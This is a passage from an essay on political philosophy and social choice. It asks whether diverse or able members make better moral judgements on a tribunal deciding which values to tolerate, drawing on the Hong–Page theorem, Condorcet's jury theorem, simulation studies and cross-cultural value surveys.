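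Gaus saw a difficulty in this too, which he called the Neighborhood Diversity Dilemma. Each added perspective puts more proposals within somebody's reach, but many of these will be too unfamiliar for the other members to evaluate. Page agrees that this is a serious problem for large social reforms, which he compares to rewriting large sections of a species' DNA without knowing what will happen. But he points out that an unexpected proposal can be easy to evaluate. If a television company plans to film in Boston, someone who thinks of cities in alphabetical order may suggest Boulder, Colorado. This might surprise colleagues who were looking at places near Boston, but they could easily find out what filming there would involve.

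Some proposals to a tribunal are like Boulder in that they have a precedent. A member from a country where religious courts handle divorce can tell the others how that system works, and the others can look at its records. Other proposals, such as a settlement meant to last for thousands of years, have no precedent, so no member can report how a similar one turned out.

The number of possible changes also rises quickly as more policies change together. For a society with twenty areas of policy, Page counts 190 ways to choose two areas to change together and 4,845 ways to choose four. A tribunal that has to admit or exclude each of twenty values has the same number of options if it wants to reverse two or four decisions at once. Page adds that the problems that most need large changes are also those where the effects are hardest to predict, and thinks that Gaus offers no way to avoid this.

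Gaus recommended an open, diverse society that looks for improvements close to its current arrangements rather than steering towards an ideal. A tribunal could follow this advice by changing a few rules at a time and revisiting them later. But this approach would be risky if people couldn't undo the settlement. If the tribunal admitted sadists and gave them a territory with its own army, it might never be able to correct the mistake.

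Page scores every society on a single measure of justice, just as options are scored in the Hong–Page theorem. The benefits of diversity he describes are therefore in finding options and working out their effects. People who disagree about ends can share these benefits but will still rank some options differently.

### Passing the baton in a bargain

Jacob Barrett goes further in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (2025), arguing that baton-passing works in bargaining between people with different values as well as in joint problem-solving, and that it can help explain gradual improvement over time. Barrett thinks critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies, because baton-passing occurs in them even though the theorem doesn't literally apply.

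Suppose a woman who left a closed community as an adult joins Priya and Jonas. She suggests list D, which excludes slaveholders, sadists and only those closed communities that stop adults from leaving. Priya and Jonas each give it 9 out of 10, more than either gives to B or C. Neither had thought of it because both had treated closed communities as a single group. Her suggestion ends the deadlock without changing anyone's values.

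The same reasoning works for longer negotiations. Suppose a group changes its draft only when every member prefers the change. It can never return to an earlier draft, because every member likes each new draft better than the last. If there are finitely many possible drafts, the bargaining must end at one where no member can think of a change that all of them prefer. Members who think differently will together come up with more changes, so the group will get stuck at fewer drafts. But the result may still depend on the order of proposals, as it did when Priya and Jonas could choose only between B and C.

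Cognitive diversity helps a group find changes that everyone would accept, but value diversity makes such changes rarer. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of preferring a given change, independently of the others. Two members will both prefer it 64% of the time, but ten will all prefer it only about 11% of the time. Members whose values are more alike will agree more often. Recruiting members from different cultures may increase both kinds of diversity, and it is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger.

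Steve Denning's review of *The Difference* describes a similar idea in Page's book. Two people, Gwen and Tess, disagree about goals and think differently. Gwen may find a solution that Tess then improves, and both may prefer the result to what they had before. The example shows that value diversity doesn't always prevent progress, but it doesn't show how often such improvements exist.

The philosopher Ryan Muldoon also treats deep differences as an opportunity to bargain. According to *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, Syndicate's introduction to a symposium on his book, people with different perspectives often differ in skills as well as preferences. Muldoon wants institutions to give them more reason to learn about one another's deepest interests, partly so that they can bargain.

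Page gives an example of how such a bargain might work. One person wants to change rules 1 and 2, another wants to change 1 and 3, and a third wants to change 1 and 4. They agree to change all four. Each person notices only the changes they asked for, so the group makes a larger change than any member could have planned.

This kind of bargain may be a good way to reform a university, but it is dangerous in a tribunal. If the change to rule 3 allowed parents to sell their children's labour, the other two members might object once they understood it, and the bargain is easy to reach because they don't understand it. Page acknowledges that the approach takes a lot of tolerance, but a tribunal has to decide what its members shouldn't tolerate.

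### Good bargains and correct verdicts

A bargain can be good for everyone who makes it and still produce a terrible verdict. Suppose a tribunal consists of a slaveholder and a sadist, neither of whom cares what the other does. They start with a draft that rules out slavery and torture, and agree to allow both. Each prefers the new draft, and if they think differently, they may even help each other close its loopholes. Baton-passing has worked as it should, but the slaves and the torture victims had no part in the bargain.

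The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 made a bargain of this kind when they agreed that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808. The compromise helped hold the states together, so it may have been a good bargain for the delegates. But it was not a correct verdict on the slave trade, and no slave took part in the convention.

Giving everyone affected a seat would prevent some of these bargains. But if every change needs unanimous consent, the slaves will refuse any draft that permits slavery, and the slaveholders will refuse any draft that forbids it. The starting draft will then stay in force, whether or not it permits slavery. Someone has to choose that draft, and the members can't choose it by bargaining unless they all prefer some draft to a breakdown.

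The terms of a bargain also depend on what each party would lose if the talks failed. A party with a large army may be able to wait longer than a party facing famine, and so get its practices admitted in return for peace. The famine may give the weaker party a good reason to accept, but it does not affect whether the practices are abhorrent.

Some constructivists could reply that a correct verdict simply is one that people would agree to under suitable conditions, so a bargain struck under those conditions could show what is right. But the conditions would have to rule out threats and ignorance, and include the victims. An actual tribunal could at best try to imitate these conditions, and a bargain among its members wouldn't show that it had succeeded.

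Bargaining can still be useful. List D is better than B and C by both Priya's and Jonas's standards, and parties who can't agree about justice may still have good reason to avoid a war. But a value tribunal's job is to set limits on what the parties can trade. If its own members bargain over those limits, a party with enough to offer can influence where they are set.

### Who is competent to sit

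For diversity to help, the members also have to be competent. In Page's view, diversity matters more than ability only among people who are already good enough at the task. He writes, for example, that nobody should expect a group of anthropologists and economists to achieve cold fusion in a physics laboratory. Brennan stresses the same point in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion?*, noting that Page doesn't expect a diverse but unsophisticated crowd to predict well.

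Employers can test for both competence and diversity. Page describes a consulting firm that asks applicants to estimate the annual sales of an ordinary product, such as size C batteries. It wants people who understand that total demand is the sum of what individual customers buy, but who divide the customers in different ways. One applicant may think of households with boys, and another of campers. The firm can recognise a good answer because it already knows how demand works.

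A test of moral competence would need similar knowledge about morality. Suppose the examiners ask whether one person may own another who has freely agreed to it, and a candidate says yes. Either the candidate or the examiners may have failed to see something important about freedom. The examiners can't mark the answer without deciding whether this form of slavery is abhorrent, which is the kind of question they wanted the tribunal to answer. A second panel appointed to choose competent examiners would face the same difficulty, and so would a third.

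The difficulty also arises in deciding whether slaveholders may sit on the body. They would regard a ruling that protects slavery as an improvement, but excluding them because their values are abhorrent already requires a judgment about values. Adding more perspectives to the selection panel doesn't help, because somebody must still decide whether slaveholders may join the panel. Gaus's approach has a related problem, because which rules everyone prefers to no rule depends on who counts as a reasonable member of the public.

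A tribunal could let adherents of every value sit but bar them from ruling on the values they hold. The organisers could apply this rule without judging whether a value is abhorrent, because they would only need to know who holds it. The rule would stop slaveholders from voting on slavery, though they could still trade votes with the sadists. It is also unclear whether a value's committed opponents should step aside too. A former member of a closed sect, for example, may hate it but also know it better than anyone else on the tribunal.

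Choosing members by lot avoids the need for a test, but then nobody has checked that the members are competent.

The organisers could instead start from a few cases they consider settled. They might require every member to reject slavery and torture, and leave only disputed practices for the tribunal to decide. People choose experts in other fields in much the same way, using what they already believe to judge who knows more. A physicist whose beliefs are wrong may find out when an experiment fails, but a tribunal may never get such a clear warning. In ancient Athens, the same method might have excluded anyone who opposed slavery. Organisers who use it should keep the list of settled cases short and publish it, so that critics can see which moral judgements the organisers made before the tribunal met.

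## Yes-or-no verdicts and shared errors

A tribunal has to rule on particular values, and each ruling places a value either inside the settlement or outside it. The economist John Weymark proved in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) that the Hong–Page theorem can't apply to a choice between two options. This seriously limits the theorem's use in politics, because deliberative assemblies often consider only two options, as Weymark (2014) noted in a working paper.

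### Why two options are too few

A short proof follows from the theorem's own conditions. Call the correct verdict x\* and the wrong one x.

1. No solver ever makes things worse, so a solver who starts at x\* stays there.
2. By the difficulty condition, each solver fails to reach x\* from at least one start. By step 1, that start must be x, so every solver who starts at x stays at x.
3. By the diversity condition, at least one solver moves away from x. This contradicts step 2.

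With only two options, anyone who can improve on the wrong verdict has already found the right one, so there is no partial progress for a colleague to build on. Dropping one of the conditions doesn't help. Without the difficulty condition, some solver may always be right, and no group can do better than that solver. Without the diversity condition, every solver may stay at the wrong verdict, and then any group will stay there too.

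The proof does not extend to three options. Suppose a community initiates boys by scarring them, and the tribunal can leave the custom alone (worth 0.2), ban it (0.6) or allow it only for consenting adults (1). One judge knows how the boys suffer and would change "leave alone" to "adults only", but sees nothing wrong with a ban. Another knows what the custom means to adults and would change a ban to "adults only", but sees nothing wrong with leaving the custom alone. Averaged over the three possible starting points, the first judge working alone scores 0.87 and the second 0.73, while together they always reach the best rule.

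So a tribunal that can choose among degrees of restriction may benefit from baton-passing. But a few extra options don't guarantee that diverse groups beat able ones. *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* (Duijf 2026) studies the choice between two options, but a preliminary test for that work ran a simulation like Hong and Page's with ten options instead of 2,000. Diverse and expert teams of nine did equally well at every level of smoothness Duijf tried.

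Some questions also have no useful middle option. For example, letting sadists torture fewer people would still permit torture. And a tribunal may split a graded question into a series of yes-or-no votes, first on whether to restrict a custom at all and then on whether to ban it.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, fits a yes-or-no vote much better. It assumes that voters make errors independently and that each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). Romaniega finds the Hong–Page theorem nearly self-evident but thinks Condorcet's theorem offers real insight, though people often misuse it too.

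If nine independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote will be right 73.3% of the time, so it is more reliable than any one judge. With 101 such judges, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among nine is right 26.7% of the time, and among 101 only about 2%. A large vote therefore improves moral judgement only if the typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong on the question.

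The theorem also needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the vote, but it need not be a realist one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a constructivist standard would work, provided society constructed it before the decision.

Even if judges are right more than half the time on average, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge when they are much better at recognising one kind of value than the other. Suppose lenient judges are right about 90% of tolerable values but only 40% of abhorrent ones. If the two kinds of case are equally common, each judge is right 65% of the time overall. A majority of nine will almost never condemn a tolerable value, but it will admit 73% of the abhorrent ones, compared with 60% for a single judge. Overall, the majority will be right 63% of the time, slightly less often than a single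 judge.

Grading values instead of voting yes or no can help, but mainly in the middle of the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2021 theorem by Morreau about groups that adopt the median (middle) grade. The median becomes more reliable as the group grows if members err independently, have the same chances of each error, and have a bias smaller than their chance of grading correctly. Bias here means the difference between a member's chances of grading too high and too low.

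Suppose the grades are "tolerable", "tolerable with limits" and "abhorrent", and each judge picks the right one only 40% of the time. If the right grade is the middle one and judges err equally often in both directions, the median of nine grades is right about 80% of the time. But if the right grade is "abhorrent", every error is too lenient. The bias is then 60%, which exceeds the 40% chance of being right. The median is right only 26.7% of the time, just as in a yes-or-no vote. At the ends of the scale, Morreau's condition requires each judge to be right more than half the time, as Condorcet's does. Using more than two grades therefore does little to correct for judges who tend to miss abhorrent values.

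### When judges make the same mistakes

In this theory, diversity helps by making judges' errors more independent. Judges with different information and ways of reasoning are less likely to be wrong about the same cases, so a majority can outvote more of their errors. Correlated errors remove some or all of this benefit. The table compares panels of nine.

| Each judge is right | How the judges err | The majority is right |
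| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Independently | 26.7% |
| 55% | Independently | 62.1% |
| 60% | Independently | 73.3% |
| 60% | All copy one judge in half of the cases | 66.7% |
| 70% | Always together | 70% |
| 70% | Independently | 90.1% |

Nine judges who are each right 70% of the time but always think alike are no better than one of them. Nine independent judges who are each right 60% of the time beat them, but nine who are right 55% of the time don't. The less able judges need to be right a little over 58% of the time to catch up, and they need to remain independent. If the 60% judges all copy one member of their panel in more than a quarter of the cases, they lose to the 70% judges who think alike. The best panel in the table is both able and independent, so an organiser who can find such people doesn't have to choose between ability and independence.

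Majorities do even better when judges tend to err on different cases. If three judges hear the same three cases and each is wrong about a different one, each judge is right about only two cases, but the majority is right about all three.

However, adding less able members can make a panel less accurate. If two judges who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 80% of the time, and the three judge independently and decide by majority, the panel is right 74.4% of the time. With eight 60% judges instead of two, it is right 78% of the time, still less often than the best judge alone. It takes a larger panel to make up for the loss of ability, unless the tribunal knows who the best judge is and gives that judge's vote more weight.

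Judges can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several common causes of votes, including shared evidence, language and concepts, and even heat or noise in the room. A secret ballot prevents judges from copying one another's votes, but they may still all be wrong if they all heard the same lying witness. In most cases, common causes make one judge's error a sign that the others are wrong too.

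Dietrich and List write in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in every courtroom and in many expert panels, all the votes arguably rest on a single body of evidence. If judges of nine nationalities all read the same misleading report about a custom, they have nine interpretations of the report but no information from outside it. Their diversity can correct a misreading of the evidence more easily than it can fill a gap in it.

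Members who bring their own evidence are more useful. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* describes a computer model in which subgroups of a population have access to different information. In the model, equal representation of these subgroups can make correct verdicts more likely, and if one subgroup has particularly strong evidence, success may depend on including it. This supports choosing members for what they know about the cases, and it supports demographic diversity only where demographic groups know different things.

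Discussion makes members' evidence more alike. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it still usually improves judgement because it gives each member more evidence, though groups sometimes share misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

Even a huge group can't overcome evidence that misleads its typical member. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases, where each judge is right 70% of the time, and misleads in the other 20%, where each is right 30% of the time. Overall, one judge is right 62% of the time and a majority of nine is right 74% of the time. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 80% but can't exceed it, because a larger panel's majority is more likely to be wrong in the misleading cases.

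### Following an opinion leader

Many models of correlated votes include an opinion leader, such as a newspaper or a famous preacher, whom each judge follows with some probability instead of deciding alone. Even a little following can do harm when judges are right 60% of the time on their own. If the leader is wrong, a judge votes correctly only by ignoring the leader and then judging correctly. For judges who follow the leader one time in six, the chance of a correct vote is then 5/6 × 60%, or 50%. If they follow more often than that, adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely whenever the leader is wrong.

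Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, uses a model of this kind to calculate the value of independence. Voters may approve any number of options, exactly one of which is correct. A group's ability, Δ, is the average margin by which its members, when deciding for themselves, are more likely to approve the correct option than any wrong one. A group is more diverse if its members have a lower probability, π, of following the leader.

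Suppose two groups start with the same Δ and π. One then raises its ability by λ, and the other lowers its probability of following the leader by ε. Karge concludes that diversity trumps ability if

ε ≥ λ(1 − π)/(1 + Δ).

In one of Karge's examples, 100 voters choose among five options, with Δ = 0.5, π = 0.2 and λ = 0.1. The threshold is about 0.053, so reducing the chance of following the leader from 20% to just under 15% helps as much as raising the margin of ability from 50 to 60 percentage points.

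The formula supports diversity less strongly than it seems to, because it compares guaranteed minimum chances of success rather than actual ones. For small groups, the guaranteed minimum is too low to be very informative. Suppose nine judges choose between two verdicts. They follow a leader 10% of the time and otherwise judge alone. Each judge is right 60% of the time when judging alone, and so is the leader. The formula guarantees the group a success rate of only about 9%, but if the leader always backs one of the two verdicts, the group will actually be right about 73% of the time.

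Comparing groups by Karge's formula can also mislead. Suppose two panels start with the same nine judges. One raises its members' accuracy from 60% to 65%, and the other cuts the chance that a member follows the leader from 10% to 2.5%. By the formula, the two changes are worth the same, but the abler panel is right about 81% of the time and the more independent one about 73%. The panels do equally well when the leader is wrong, but the abler one does better when the leader is right, partly because its members follow the leader more often. The formula suits an organiser who mainly fears being misled, for example by propaganda. It doesn't show that a small tribunal should generally prefer independence to ability.

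### Experts with overlapping sources

In Duijf's model, small groups deliberate before choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each member consults a few sources, such as a newspaper, an argument or a personal experience, and accepts the option that most of them support. Each source has a fixed chance of supporting the correct option, and the sources err independently. Two members who consult the same sources tend to make the same mistakes.

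One of Duijf's examples has 18 sources and teams of three people, who consult three sources each. If four sources are 60% reliable and the rest 59%, the experts consult only the best four between them, while a diverse team can consult nine. If each team pools its evidence and tosses a coin in a tie, the experts are right about 65% of the time and the diverse team about 71%. If the best four sources are instead 90% reliable and the rest no better than chance, the experts are right 97% of the time. A diverse team is then right about 90% of the time if it consults all four good sources, and half the time if it consults none of them.

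In the main simulations, each team had nine members, and each member had five sources out of a total of 13 or 17. The sources' reliability varied by ten percentage points on either side of an average, which Duijf set at five levels from 55% to 75%. To reach a decision, members either voted according to their own opinions, pooled their evidence and counted each piece once, or pooled it and gave extra weight to evidence that several members mentioned.

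Under all three ways of deciding, expert teams did better when the sources' average reliability was 55% or 60%, and diverse teams did better when it was 70% or 75%. At 65%, experts had a slight advantage, except when there were 17 sources and members pooled their evidence. Diverse teams thus did best when nearly every source was useful. Consulting more sources did harm when some were close to chance or worse.

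The experts gained little by voting together because their sources and opinions overlapped. Nine experts consulted only nine sources between them, and any two disagreed at most a quarter of the time. Their vote was at most 1.7 percentage points better than their best member alone.

Duijf applies these results to small citizens' assemblies. Research on elections suggests that uninformed voters do better than a coin toss but worse than informed voters, so Duijf considers the settings with less reliable sources more realistic. He concludes that such assemblies should put expertise before diversity. Duijf's conclusion is a problem for Landemore's argument because, like hers, it concerns small groups that deliberate, and it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of Hong and Page's model.

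The conclusion is harder to apply to a value tribunal. In the model, the computer can calculate each person's true chance of being right, and the experts are the people with the highest chance. An organiser who doesn't know which moral sources are reliable might appoint nine people who all rely on the same bad ones. The assumption that sources err independently is also doubtful for moral questions, since religious teachings, laws and family customs may all contain the same prejudice.

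### Good clues and bad clues

*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer, 2012), an older simulation study, also compares able and diverse groups on choices between two options. The simulated members judge which option scores higher on some scale, such as which of two flowers has more nectar. They have five clues, each of which either favours one option or doesn't distinguish them. Every member checks one clue at a time, decides by the first clue that distinguishes the options, and then votes.

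The diverse members check the clues in random order. The able members all check them from the most reliable to the least, so they always agree, and a group of able members is no better than one.

When the clues' reliability ranged only from 67% to 71%, groups of five or more random searchers beat the able group. When it ranged from 54% to 86%, even 100 random searchers did far worse than the able group. This simulation supports the idea, which Duijf leaves for future research, that a wider spread of reliability would favour experts.

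Luan and colleagues then had the able members learn the order from experience, each from a different sample of cases. With small samples, they learned somewhat different orders and so no longer always agreed. In the setting with similar clues, five of these partly trained members did slightly better than five random searchers. Training them all on the same complete set of cases improved each member but made them all use the same order again, so the group did worse and lost to the random searchers.

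Random mistakes in reading the clues had a similar effect. They made every individual less accurate, but a moderate number made groups more accurate in every setting. Luan and colleagues suggest that the mistakes helped by making members consult different clues. Each member's mistakes were independent, which matters because a misreading shared by all members would have added no diversity.

A tribunal's clues might include whether people can leave a practice, whether anyone suffers, and whether outsiders find it disgusting. If the first two are far better guides than the third, members who know this should do better than members who weigh all three equally, whatever countries they come from. If many clues are about equally good, the tribunal gains more from members who notice different ones. Nobody can measure how reliable each clue is without a list of correct verdicts, though most people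 would probably agree that disgust is a poor guide.

### Averaging estimates

Tribunals also need to estimate quantities, such as how many people a practice harms. The diversity prediction theorem, on which Landemore based her claim about voting, applies to such estimates. Suppose three members estimate what percentage of adults in a closed community would leave if they could. The true figure is 50, and the members guess 30, 60 and 75.

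- Their errors are 20, 10 and 25, so the average squared error is (400 + 100 + 625)/3 = 375.
- Their average guess is 55. The guesses differ from it by 25, 5 and 20, so the diversity is (625 + 25 + 400)/3 = 350.
- The group's guess of 55 is wrong by 5, so its squared error is 25, which is 375 − 350.

This subtraction always gives the group's squared error. Each member's error is the difference between the member's guess and the group's average, plus the error of that average. When we square the members' errors and average them, the terms that multiply the two parts together cancel, because differences from an average always sum to zero. The average squared error is therefore the diversity plus the group's squared error.

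As Romaniega objected to Landemore, more diversity does not always mean less error, because changing the guesses usually changes the average squared error too. A group can even do better with less diversity. If a fourth member joins these three and guesses 35, diversity falls to 337.5, but the average guess becomes exactly right.

Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page explains the madness of crowds by saying that a large group error requires large average error and small diversity. Only the first condition is necessary, because diversity can also be large if the average error is larger still. Romaniega notes that Page gets this right in a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*, which warns against simply choosing the people whose guesses differ most.

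The group needs members who err in opposite directions. If the true figure is 50 and the guesses are 60, 70 and 80, the members differ, but they all guess too high. Their average is 70, and recruiting more people with the same tendency won't bring it down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average of many independent guesses approaches the truth only if the guesses have no overall bias.

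### The moral errors of an age

A culturally mixed tribunal should be good at catching errors that only one culture makes. Foot-binding was a Chinese custom, and judges who grew up elsewhere would have had no reason to think breaking a girl's feet was normal. If one of nine judges defended it out of habit, the other eight could outvote them. But the same majority might condemn a harmless custom because it seemed strange, so the benefit depends on outsiders judging the custom better than insiders do.

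Slavery is a much harder test. Ancient Greece, Rome and China, the Islamic caliphates, many West African kingdoms and the Aztecs all had slaves. Slaves resisted and some free people objected, but the people most likely to sit on a tribunal commonly accepted slavery. Nine judges from nine of these societies would have had different languages, religions and laws, and might still have agreed that one person may own another.

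These judges may have reached the idea separately. The Romans and the Aztecs never had contact, yet both held slaves. Similar circumstances can lead separate societies to the same mistake, for instance when powerful people in each society profit from forced labour and can silence the labourers. Choosing judges from societies that have never met therefore doesn't ensure that their errors are independent.

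Suppose each of the nine judges has a 10% chance of recognising that slavery is abhorrent. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, a majority will recognise it less than one time in a thousand, while a single judge chosen at random would recognise it one time in ten. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, and adding judges from other slaveholding societies would make the result worse.

If one objection were instead enough to exclude a value, the nine judges would exclude slavery 61% of the time. But if each judge also had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to any given tolerable value, they would exclude 61% of tolerable values too, because a single mistaken objection would be enough.

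Nobody knows how many errors of this kind people share today. If factory farming is one, a tribunal with members from every country might approve it by a large majority, and its members would probably take their agreement as a sign that they were right. Agreement across cultures is good evidence only if some members would probably have noticed a mistake.

Differences in social position within a society may matter more here than differences between societies. Nine slaveholders from nine empires would come from different cultures, but none of them would know what it is like to be a slave. If a slave from any of those empires replaced one of them, the slave could tell the others, but would still need to persuade four of them to win a majority vote.

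## How far background predicts moral views

Organisers can't see how candidates think, so they may choose them by nationality, sex or religion instead. This adds cognitive diversity only if people from different backgrounds tend to think differently. The argument for a diverse tribunal starts from that assumption, which Hong and Page left unproved. Their term "identity diversity" also covers training and expertise, as well as ethnicity and culture. Even if identity in this broad sense were closely correlated with ways of thinking, the reason might be that engineers think differently from lawyers, not that Kenyans think differently from Koreans.

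In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that identity can partly stand in for ways of thinking, because people often reason by analogy with their own experiences, which tend to differ by identity. Page expects the connection to be most direct in public policy, where life experience affects how people see an issue, and less direct in science and technology. A value tribunal's cases are closer to public policy than to science or technology. But Page supports the connection mainly with reasoning and examples, and calls identity a "crude proxy" for cognitive diversity.

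Some of the examples show that a demographic label can be a crude guide to how people think. The label "African American" covers a recent immigrant from Nairobi, the grandson of a Mississippi sharecropper, and the daughter of an Illinois dentist. If a company hires African American engineers only from one university and one internship programme, its employees may still think alike even though they differ in race.

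In an interview for the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Office Hours*, Page makes a stronger claim, that a team without identity diversity "can be only so cognitively diverse". Both claims could be true, since identity diversity may be necessary for a wide range of ideas without guaranteeing one. Page also says there that identities drive people's interests and goals, so members recruited by identity may also differ in their goals.

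### Values within and between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much people's values differ by country, using three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. On average, differences between countries accounted for only a little over 10% of the variation in people's values, though the share was higher for conformity, tradition and security.

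If a tenth of the variation in values lies between countries, two people from different countries will typically differ only about 5% more than two people from the same country. A panel drawn at random from one typical country would then have about 90% as much variation in values as a panel drawn from the whole world.

*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) measured how much different groups' answers overlap. The overlap is 100% if two groups' answers are distributed identically and 0% if they have no answers in common. The paper used World Values Survey data from 86,272 people in 60 countries, with 22 measures that included basic values, trust and moral attitudes.

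| People grouped by | Average overlap | Lowest overlap between two groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 84% | 6%, on sexual and personal morality |
| Religion | About 90% | 66%, on domestic violence (Evangelicals and Hindus) |
| Age | 96% | 65%, on the value of excitement (oldest and youngest) |
| Income | 96% | 79%, on left-right politics |
| Education | 96% | 74%, on sexual and personal morality |
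| Sex | 97% | 90%, on the value of excitement |

If the answers in two countries follow bell curves of equal width that overlap by 84%, a random person from the higher-scoring country will outscore a random person from the other about 61% of the time. For men and women, whose answers overlap by 97%, the figure is about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A tribunal with equal numbers of men and women may be fairer than an all-male one, but these surveys give little reason to expect it to hold a much wider range of values.

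The averages are less reassuring about the cases a tribunal would hear, because they include measures such as trust in science, while a tribunal would spend most of its time on the questions that divide people most. Pakistanis averaged 1.6 and Dutch people 6.7 on a ten-point scale of how justifiable they found conduct such as abortion and homosexuality. Answers in Rwanda and Sweden about violence such as a man beating his wife overlapped by only 28%, although the average Rwandan also considered such violence more wrong than right.

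Some of these gaps have widened. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent, the figures were 18% and 49%. Most of the worldwide divergence happened in the earlier surveys, and it has since slowed.

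Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries of similar wealth tend to have similar values, and that neighbouring countries have grown more alike. Nine members from rich Western countries would therefore probably bring less variety than nine from different regions. Opinion is also more divided within India and South Africa than within Sweden and Norway, so one Indian member would represent the range of opinion in their country less well than one Swedish member would.

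These surveys mostly measure what people approve of, not how they reach their opinions. Two people who rate divorce differently on a ten-point scale may have different values or may expect different effects on children, and their ratings don't distinguish between the two. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* comes a little closer to people's thinking by asking them for examples of particular values. The examples usually varied more within countries than between them, and people could usually tell which value an example from another country was meant to illustrate. This suggests that a tribunal's members would generally understand one another when they discussed values such as loyalty or freedom, even if they ranked those values differently.

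### Judging the same act

A more direct test is to ask people from different societies to judge the same act. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small traditional communities. In one story a man takes someone else's bag, and in another a man poisons a village well. Some listeners heard that the man acted deliberately, and others heard that it was an accident. Other versions left out his intention but gave him a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much punishment the man deserved and what others would think of him.

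Across all ten societies, an intention or motive raised the odds of a harsher rating about fivefold. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. It wasn't statistically significant overall among the Himba, herders in Namibia, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. But the study averaged only about 32 people per society, so it could easily have missed a modest effect in either place.

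The researchers also tested possible excuses for hitting someone. Nearly every society excused a man who hit someone in self-defence, or who hit someone blocking his way to a bucket he needed to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes made people much more lenient in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. No society was more lenient towards a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed that toughening people up was praiseworthy.

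This last result suggests that when a tribunal judges someone with sincere but unusual values, members from very different societies may agree that sincerity doesn't excuse harm. However, the man in the story went against the prevailing view in his own community. People might be more lenient towards someone who followed a custom that everyone around him accepted.

Clark Barrett, who led the study, later argued against reading it as a ranking of cultures by how much they care about intentions. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) argues that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. In many parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest causes crop failures and accidents whether or not the couple knew they were related. But the same people distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken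 by accident and killing it on purpose. American law holds the owner of a wild animal responsible for injuries it causes, whatever the owner intended.

The 2016 data give this view some support, since the weight people gave to intentions varied about as much with the kind of offence as with the society. Barrett and Saxe also cite a source of variation about twice as large, which is how severely each society judges each kind of offence regardless of intention. This is weaker evidence for their view because it is itself a difference between societies.

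Their explanation of the well story shows how differences in background could help a tribunal. People who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in a well, so they blame even a man who believed the substance was harmless. A member from a dry region could explain this to colleagues who had always had piped water, and they might change their minds. But if the members agree about the danger and still disagree about whether an honest mistake is an excuse, they probably disagree about values.

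*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also provides some evidence of differences in reasoning. People in collectivist cultures more often justify moral judgements by convention, while people in individualist cultures more often use abstract principles. This is some of the best support for the first link, since a panel with both kinds of member would probably consider more arguments. But the difference may partly reflect values. Someone who appeals to convention may be using it as a guide to what works, or may believe that people have a duty to follow it.

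### Widely shared judgements

Other studies found a lot of agreement across cultures. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked internet users in 233 countries and territories whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and collected about 40 million decisions. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in many Asian countries. The participants were volunteers with internet access, so they may have been more alike than the populations of their countries are. But *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of small-scale farmers in Nicaragua, also found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several.

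The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours, being brave and respecting other people's property. They reported in 2019 that, where the records included a moral judgement of these behaviours, the societies almost always considered them good.

Societies that agree at this level can still reach terrible verdicts. Two societies can both praise respect for property while one of them counts slaves as property. The study also doesn't show which norm takes priority when two conflict, for example when loyalty to relatives requires someone to hide a crime. A tribunal's hardest cases are likely to involve such conflicts, or disagreements about whom a norm protects.

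People in different societies may also share a bias. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* tested adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies. It found substantial evidence that people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. Most members of an international tribunal will live far from any given practice, and the local authorities may well approve of it. If the members all have this bias, they will tend to be too lenient in the same cases, even if they come from many countries.

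### Who gets onto international bodies

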